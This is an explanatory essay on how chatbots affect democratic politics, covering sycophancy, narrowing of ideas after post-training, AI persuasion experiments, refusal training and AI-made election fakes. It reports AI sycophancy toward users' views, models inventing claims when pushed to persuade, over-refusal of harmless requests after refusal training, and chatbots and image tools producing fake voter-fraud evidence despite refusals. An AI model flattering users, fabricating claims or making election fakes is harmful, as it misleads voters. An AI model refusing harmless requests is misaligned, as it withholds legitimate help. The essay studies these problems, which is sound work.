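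The results are worse for personal quarrels than for politics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. One likely reason quarrels differ from politics is that a chatbot's training data includes arguments on both sides of an issue like gun control, but the chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel. It would be a mistake to assume that these results apply equally to politics.

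In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared chatbot advice with no advice. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing or sharing money, after saying which way they leaned. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted otherwise. Apparently, even flattering answers gave users enough new information to bring them closer together. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. However, few of the tasks were political, and none involved an issue as charged as abortion.

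### The filter-bubble comparison

In the 2010s, many people similarly feared that social media algorithms would enclose users in "filter bubbles" of opinions they already held. Later research found such bubbles rarer and less harmful than expected. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment around the 2020 American election that cut the amount of content some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. The users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

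The short experiments with chatbots suggest the same, and chatbot users still hear about politics from family, television and other sources. But a Facebook feed mixes many sources and shows who posted what, while a chatbot writes each answer privately for one person, with no party label. All the experiments on whether chatbots harden opinions measured people's views immediately after brief conversations, so none can rule out a gradual effect from a year of using an assistant that has information about the user's politics.

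### When chatbots correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also weaken beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Most discussed the theory with a model that offered counterevidence. Their average belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. In the second experiment, 23% of the believers came to think the theory was more likely false than true.

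The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did instructing the model to inform rather than persuade. Only a ban on facts and reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect, to 3.8 points. A single tailored message kept about 79% of it. The method therefore doesn't depend on special trust in machines or on a long, friendly conversation, and a developer could get much of the benefit by having its chatbot supply relevant counterevidence as a matter of course. (A campaign could use well-chosen facts to persuade in the same way.)

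Belief in election rumours changed less. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 election. Before reading rumours about voter fraud or voter rolls, one group received AI-written material refuting them and a control group received material on other topics. Belief in the rumours, on a scale from 0 to 10, was then 0.32 points lower in the first group, mostly because reading the rumours had raised belief in the control group. The difference was still 0.20 points after the election. Trust in the national count was initially 0.16 points higher in the first group, but this difference was no longer distinguishable from zero after the election, whose result had shifted Republicans' trust by about a full point. Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as chatbots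 did, so an election office could publish the material without a chatbot.

How long such effects last depends on the belief. Costello and colleagues' latest experiments measured belief only right after the conversation, but in their original 2024 experiments, belief was still lower two months later. The election study followed people for a week or two. In Argyle and colleagues' gun-control trial, AI suggestions made conversations more civil without changing anyone's position on guns, which may be better for a democracy than changing their positions.

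### Will the fixes survive commercial pressure?

Evidence on what users want is mixed. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more inclined to return. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes the *Times* as reporting that OpenAI's safer chatbot led to "less usage". But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that 54 other models from eight companies were, on average, about as sycophantic as the ordinary version, with no upward trend.

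These findings fit together if users like agreement up to a point and today's products are already near that point. Competition would then discourage another update like the one in April 2025, but it would give no company a reason to make its chatbot much less agreeable than it is now. GPT-5.1's result in the memory test shows that a developer can do better on at least one measure. To maintain that improvement, the developer would have to accept some loss of user satisfaction whenever the two conflict.

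Rewriting a chatbot's instructions gives deployers only limited control over whether it adopts a user's views. Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. This changed the models' starting positions but hardly changed how far a user could move them. Deployers have more control over what the chatbot learns about people. A public library's assistant, for example, does not need to store anyone's political views.

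Outside testers can ask a chatbot the same question while posing as many different users, with realistic histories, and publish how much the facts in its answers change. Regulators could require developers to run such tests before major updates, and to let independent researchers compare consenting users who have memory turned on with those who have it off. Regulators would only have to check whether users of different politics get the same facts, without deciding which political opinions are correct. Users' complaints exposed the problem with the 2025 update because the flattery was absurd, but users are much less likely to complain about a chatbot that politely leaves out the other side's best evidence.

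## Can training keep AI from narrowing the range of political ideas?

Chatbots may cause belief homogenization by giving everyone much the same answer. This is the opposite problem to sycophancy, which gives people with different politics different answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that fewer arguments and fewer ways of describing a problem may reach public debate, though they do not expect a whole population to adopt one ideology. They draw on decades of media research, which found that news outlets influence which issues people think about and what they see as the problem, but seldom change people's minds outright. Slant in a chatbot's private answers is also harder for rivals to challenge publicly than slant in a newspaper.

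Post-training causes much of the narrowing, so developers can probably undo some of it. Simple changes to prompts also make answers somewhat more varied. But the studies so far mostly measure variety in metaphors, book reviews and short essays, and none shows that a change in training widened a political debate. A single company can also do little about how closely its rivals' models resemble its own.

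### How five explanations become two

Suppose ten people ask a model why rents in their city are so high. Before post-training, the model imitates the text it learned from, so its answers roughly match the mix of explanations in that text. The ten answers blame five causes, two answers for each: planning rules, investors, landlords' market power, population growth and low wages. After post-training, eight answers blame planning rules and two blame investors.

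One way to measure the loss is to group the answers by meaning and calculate their entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e^H is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. Before post-training every share is 0.2, so H is 1.61 and the effective number is 5. Afterwards the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so H is 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65. It is below two because one of the two surviving explanations dominates. The result also depends on who does the grouping, since someone who treats investors and landlords as one explanation will count less variety from the start.

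RLHF can narrow the range of explanations a model gives even if raters have nothing against the ones that are lost. The formula for sycophancy applies here too. If answers about planning rules score two points higher than the other four kinds, their share rises from 20% to 65% when β, the strength of the training, is 1, and to 93% when β is 2. If all five kinds score the same, their shares do not change. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the reward model gives equally good answers equal scores.

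Reward models are not good at scoring answers that people like equally or disagree about. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. A reward model with this weakness will score one answer above another that people like just as much, and training will then magnify the difference.

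Researchers have most consistently identified post-training as a cause of narrower answers, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), but other steps also contribute, including the choice of training data and the way a model picks each word. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a newer method, which rewards reasoning models for reaching answers a program can check, makes their reasoning more consistent but less varied.

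### From book reviews to essays

The clearest evidence about post-training comes from comparing versions of one model. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, collected ten human reviews of each of 742 books and had models review the same books. On a scale of positivity from 0 to 1, human reviews averaged above 0.95 for only 2.8% of the books. The figure was 5.9% for Llama 2 before post-training, 44.7% for a version trained on example conversations, and 82.1% for a version trained with RLHF. These models are more than three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the comparison suggests that the narrowing came mainly from post-training rather than the original training text.

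In one experiment, people who wrote with a model trained on human feedback produced slightly more similar essays. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 writers produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers produced a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT was statistically significant. At one setting of the study's measure, 94% of the main points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 88% in those written with InstructGPT.

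The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the models wrote about a third of the text. The extra similarity came from the passages InstructGPT wrote, while the passages people wrote themselves hardly changed. This is fairly reassuring because it suggests that people borrowed sentences without adopting the model's habits. But the writers used InstructGPT for fewer than three essays each on average, so the experiment cannot show what happens over months. It also cannot show how much help people would choose to take, because the researchers required at least five requests for suggestions per essay.

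### Do rival companies' models agree?

Using models from several companies would offset the narrowing if each model favoured different answers, but Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave similar answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users, and used a program to score how similar each pair of answers was in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For answers to the same request, those from one model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and those from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

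In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20% and 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but less than it first appeared.

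Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Even so, their data show strong agreement between different companies' models. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when they counted every comparison in every answer, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor. Most of the variety came from answers that listed several metaphors, which matters for the choice of remedy.

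These studies did not measure newspaper columns, speeches or letters to officials, which are the important texts for democracy. A review of the wider research, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), warns of a significant risk to diversity of thought but says researchers still have much to learn about it. Opinion pages and public comments from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could provide the missing human baseline.

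### Even-handed between two views

Developers have paid more attention to political slant, a separate problem. In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests for it. Anthropic gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the answers, their treatment of counterarguments and the number of refusals. OpenAI asks about the same topics in wording that ranges from liberal to conservative, and looks for signs of bias such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own.

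Tests like these can catch a chatbot that argues well for one party and weakly for the other. They are much less likely to detect that both essays leave out a view neither party holds. In the rent example, a model that blamed planning rules half the time and investors the other half might look perfectly balanced, even though it left out three of the five explanations.

Outside researchers still find some slant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average. But Törnberg and Schimmel's audit found that the same models gave much more conservative answers to someone who claimed to be a Republican, so a single slant score partly reflects what the model infers about the tester.

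### Do ordinary answers change opinions?

Early experiments used models that researchers had slanted on purpose. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with a model that favoured one side, and the writers' stated views moved towards the model's. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes a later experiment in which openly biased chatbots often swayed people by reframing the topic. Framing can influence people even without partisan claims or false information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending, and those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values made different choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

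More recent studies have tested models that were not told to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was subtle and occurred even when the questions were neutral and the summaries accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Yousefi and Madsen, which tested chatbots without instructions to persuade, as evidence that everyday political conversations can change people's views.

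*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest of these experiments, randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Among those who discussed national political issues, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared the changes with earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens had read balanced material on the same 65 proposals, questioned experts and debated in small groups. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction in both settings. This complicates the case against default influence, because some of that influence may simply come from people learning more about a policy.

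Opinions did not converge either. The spread of views grew slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than among people who had discussed travel. In the deliberative polls, both the spread of views and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk. The chatbots left that gap almost unchanged. A narrower range of arguments can evidently coexist with a wide range of opinions, at least after one ten-minute conversation.

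The six models had almost the same effect on opinion, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently. This somewhat eases the fear that one company is steering its users, but it also means that a user who distrusts one chatbot's influence may be influenced in much the same way by another.

Warning users about slant can also make AI less effective at correcting their misconceptions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people were warned about political bias.

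### What the remedies gain and what they cost

Before post-training, the spread of Llama 2's book reviews was close to that of human reviews, which suggests that there is variety to recover. The formula also suggests that a developer could do this by collecting many ratings per answer and training the reward model to give equal scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues argue for changes in training but, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, do not demonstrate one that works.

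Restoring all the original variety would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that models' programming solutions used fewer methods than human ones but were more than twice as likely to be correct, and they warn that reproducing the full range of human text could bring back toxic material. Variety also doesn't help when a question has one right answer, such as the date of a voting deadline. A developer would have to separate these questions from open ones, and political opponents often disagree about which is which.

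Developers can try to make a model's output more varied by having it choose unlikely words more often. This failed with Llama 2. Even at high randomness, the models' reviews were much less varied than those of human reviewers. At the most random settings that Wu and colleagues report for the basic prompt, only about half of the reviews were well-formed.

Prompting Llama 2 to write as a particular person cut the share of books with almost entirely positive reviews from 82% to 58%, compared with 2.8% for human-written reviews. Schaeffer and colleagues told newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled.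 They did not check the quality of the answers.

Asking for several answers at once looks more promising. Of the 37 metaphors for time in one study's data, 26 appeared only in answers that offered a list. The models could produce these alternatives but seldom did when giving a single answer. A developer could therefore have its chatbot begin an answer about rents with four or five competing explanations, even if the user didn't ask for them. The answer would be longer, and the model would still select which explanations to include.

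In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues proposed "pluralistic alignment", which means training models to reflect many people's values, and distinguished three ways to do it. A model could present the range of reasonable views in one answer, take on whichever perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as people in a given population hold it. The first approach requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, the second can easily make a model sycophantic, and the third is meant to give different people different answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues add that much of this work sorts people into predefined groups, such as by age or culture, which can lead to stereotyping.

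A newspaper or ministry can use models from more than one company. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers varied in about 17 independent directions for a typical model and 44 for all fifteen models together. Some of that gain comes from having fifteen times as many answers. The buyer also has to pay for extra contracts and testing, and decide what to do when the models disagree. The gain in variety may be larger for values than for metaphors, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that models reflect their creators' ideological commitments.

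### When every developer trains alike

One developer's improvements reach only its own users and may not make its model less similar to other developers' models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the poet prompt raised variety within a typical model by 66% but variety between models by only 26%, and on another measure variety between models did not increase at all. If every company tells its model to be original, the models may all depart from their usual answers in similar ways.

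The causes of the similarity are also partly outside any one company's control. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but the researchers cannot check this because companies keep the details secret. As AI-written text spreads across the web, the next models will learn from it too. Regulators could require companies to tell independent researchers how much AI-written text they train on. Researchers can already ask all the major models the same political questions every year and calculate the effective number of explanations in the combined answers. Companies have little reason to do this for their rivals' models.

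Commercial pressure will help in some areas, because companies that want AI to make scientific discoveries need models that explore unusual ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this pressure to be weak in government communications, legal work and everyday questions, where customers usually prefer consistent, cautious wording. Many people come across political language in these same areas.

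Public bodies can gather a wider range of views by asking people directly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes online platforms that limit how often each person can comment, ask participants to engage with other people's views before adding their own, and map where opinions differ. AI can summarise thousands of comments on such a platform at little cost. But AI summaries, like training text, often underrepresent minority views, so the organisers need to check each summary against the original comments before officials rely on it.

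## Can developers limit how well AI persuades voters?

Chatbots can shift political opinions even when nobody has instructed them to. A campaign, lobby group or foreign government can also instruct a model to change people's minds. In experiments, people who chat with such a model for about ten minutes move several points towards the position it argues for, often further than they would after watching a campaign advertisement or talking to a skilled human.

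Developers can make a model's arguments more accurate and train it to refuse some requests. They have much less control over how persuasive it is, because a customer can make it more persuasive with a short instruction, and a well-funded group can increase persuasiveness further with an open-weight model. At present, AI persuasion is limited mainly because few voters choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

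### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's side than a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

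In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change views of candidates. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The American effects were probably smaller because most voters already had firm views of both candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

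*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement. Its two experiments covered 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least, but the range was narrow. On the tuition issue, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8, so a campaign would lose little by switching to another company's model.

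AI was also more persuasive than expert humans. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 words at once.

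### Why personal details add so little

Many people feared that AI would persuade voters by tailoring its arguments to each one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than when they debated a person without them.

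The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in September 2026, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether the details make no difference or a large one.

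Larger experiments suggest that personalisation has a small benefit. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues put personal details in the prompt, trained models on personalised conversations, and used a reward model that took the details into account. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The three early trials that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed found no significant gain.

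One likely reason is that people reveal their concerns as they talk, so any chatbot can address those concerns without a profile. Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, which left it little room for the facts that later studies found most persuasive.

### Who controls each lever

The *Levers* experiments show how much each method adds to a model's persuasiveness, and the methods differ in who can use them.

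| Change | Added opinion change (percentage points) | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Companies that build the largest models |
| A developer's newer post-training (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 | The developer |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained for persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 | Anyone with enough conversation data and technical skill |
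| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | Anyone who can write a prompt |
| Personal details about the user | 0.4 | Anyone who has the details |

The largest gain in persuasiveness came from an ordinary product update. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. That is slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Developers therefore strongly influence how persuasive their products are, whether or not they intend to.

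Outsiders can achieve much of the same effect. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on models that stay on a company's servers, but it added just 0.6 points to their effect on average.

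The main obstacle for outsiders who want to train a more persuasive model is getting the data. They need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions were measured before and after. A government or large party could pay for that, but a lone activist probably could not. However, telling a model to use facts is free and makes it more persuasive by as much as this training does.

### Why more facts bring more errors

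Models told to use facts were more persuasive than those told to tell stories, appeal to moral values or listen like a canvasser. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots were far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

But the extra claims were less reliable. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Waldron that a model pushed to make more and more claims may run out of accurate ones and start inventing others.

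The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People also do not notice the errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

Accuracy is therefore a realistic goal for developers. Training Llama models on examples of persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without a detectable change in persuasiveness. More accurate chatbots would tell voters fewer falsehoods but would probably persuade them about as much. Rand points out that a chatbot can also mislead people with accurate facts by leaving others out. An accuracy requirement would also affect the parties unequally. In all three countries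 that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, so a developer that enforced the requirement would probably be accused of bias.

The facts instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used it, GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while Claude's and Grok's rose only slightly.

Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies they compared, arguing with facts about the issue won the fewest signatures. The chatbots mostly mobilised people who already supported the cause, so a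 developer that tests only for changes of opinion could miss this effect.

### Where refusal training draws the line

A developer could instead train its model to refuse to persuade voters. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in August 2025, all four models argued for the side they were assigned in every conversation.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training on examples of refusals raised the refusal rate for the unwanted requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate from 2% to 74% on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

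Training a model on matched pairs of requests made it more precise about which requests it refused. The two requests in a pair share a topic but differ in purpose. For example, one might ask for a message to frighten pensioners about a hospital tax, and the other might ask how the tax would affect pensioners. In a separate comparison, adding the harmless request from each pair to the training data cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. These results come from tests of one small model, with other AI models as judges, but they suggest that developers don't have to block whole political topics.

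Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, which López-Ávila and colleagues call a normative choice. A first-time council candidate who wants help with a leaflet is also asking for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

Refusals are also easy to get around, because facts account for much of a message's persuasive effect. A campaign can ask a model for the ten best pieces of evidence for rent control, a request no developer should refuse, and put them in its own messages.

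### Bans on campaigning and rules on manipulation

Usage policies can forbid political campaigns from using a model for tasks it would otherwise perform. OpenAI has prohibited using its models for campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until 2025, when it began allowing ordinary political writing and limited the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Such policies work only if the company detects violations. According to press reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

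OpenAI also used to assess persuasion risk before releasing a model, and in 2024 it rated its o1 model a "medium" risk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) objects that the rating relied mainly on people's judgments of how persuasive the messages were, which rarely match how much messages change minds.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and said it would address it through usage policies and investigations of misuse. One argument for this is that holding back one model does little if campaigns can get similar results from others. But a company that stops measuring persuasion could release an update without noticing that it made the model more persuasive and less accurate, as an update to GPT-4o did.

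By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess their most advanced models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. But signing is voluntary, Meta declined, and each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk. The code should produce better measurements, but whether it reduces manipulation depends on what companies do with them.

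### Warning the voter

Warnings can make people harder to persuade without any change to the model. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on their opinions by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable further effect, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

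Few other defences have such direct evidence of an effect on people. The wording seems to matter, because simply labelling a chatbot as AI does much less. Chen and colleagues found that the same model was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

The warning appeared just before a single conversation, and people might learn to ignore it if they saw it every day. It could also weaken useful corrections, as the warning about political bias did when ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. Developers can display a warning in their own apps, but a campaign that builds its own chatbot has an incentive to leave it out. Lawmakers would have to require it, perhaps as part of rules on disclosing AI use in politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes such rules as emerging in the United States,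 Britain and the EU.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign first has to get voters' attention. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter. Their method amounts to the formula

cost per persuaded voter = c / (e · d)

where c is the cost of one contact, e is the effect in a survey experiment, and d is the share of that effect that remains outside the survey. They set e at 5 percentage points, roughly the effect still present about a month later for both chatbots and a human persuader's video. An online video advertisement cost about 5 cents per view. They assumed that only 1% of its effect would remain in real life, which gives 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

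The estimates for chatbots assumed that the whole effect would remain. Recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people a dollar to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and using a survey panel lowered it to $48.

Chatbots look cheaper mainly because the estimates use different values of d. The advertisement's 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot options. If the same 14% applied to chatbots, they would cost roughly $340 to $530. People who choose to chat probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so d may well be higher for chatbots. Newer models are also more persuasive than the ones in this study, but the estimates still do not show that chatbots are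 cheaper.

Reaching enough people is even harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If a campaign reached 1% of voters and shifted the count by ten votes for every 100 people it reached, it would change the overall result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Voters may also resent campaign outreach by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain about outreach by AI and by humans. People found AI outreach less acceptable and thought worse of the organisations behind it, but they were not consistently less willing to take part. Campaigns may therefore be deterred more by damage to their reputation than by a lack of participants.

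The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election or keep talking to them.

The developers of popular chatbots already have an audience, because people ask their products about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers can fully control this in their own products. They can publish any positions their models will not defend and let outside researchers run paired tests for slant, like Anthropic's, on each ballot question before an election.

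## Can developers stop their tools from being used for election fakes and propaganda?

Nearly all voters see pictures and news stories that other people have shared, while most will never talk to a campaign's chatbot. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use an AI tool to fake a photograph, clone a candidate's voice or write articles under an invented reporter's name, then rely on social media and news sites to spread the result.

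Developers can ban accounts that misuse their tools, mark the files the tools produce, and train the tools to refuse requests for election fakes and propaganda. In 2026 one large company made its image generator refuse more reliably within a few months, so refusals can be improved. But better refusals would probably prevent only a small share of deliberate deception, because a blocked user can usually get the same fake elsewhere.

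### Asking for fake evidence of fraud

The Brennan Center's text tests showed that chatbots reject familiar election myths. The same study, which ran from February to August 2026, also tested whether AI tools would manufacture evidence for those myths. The researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that anyone could give to an image generator. Norden told Hendrix that all the chatbots gave advice on making content convincing, but most would not write the prompts, on the grounds that this would spread deceptive material. xAI's Grok wrote them, warning that some could lead to civil unrest but noting that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

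Every tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing fakes. Ahmed, who worked on the study, describes fakes of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added details the researchers had not requested, such as government seals and the likenesses of real officials.

Refusals were inconsistent even within one product. The slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one marked as fictional. The faster version removed the mark on request. In another case, one company's tool left the incriminating detail out of the requested scene, and a rival's tool added it.

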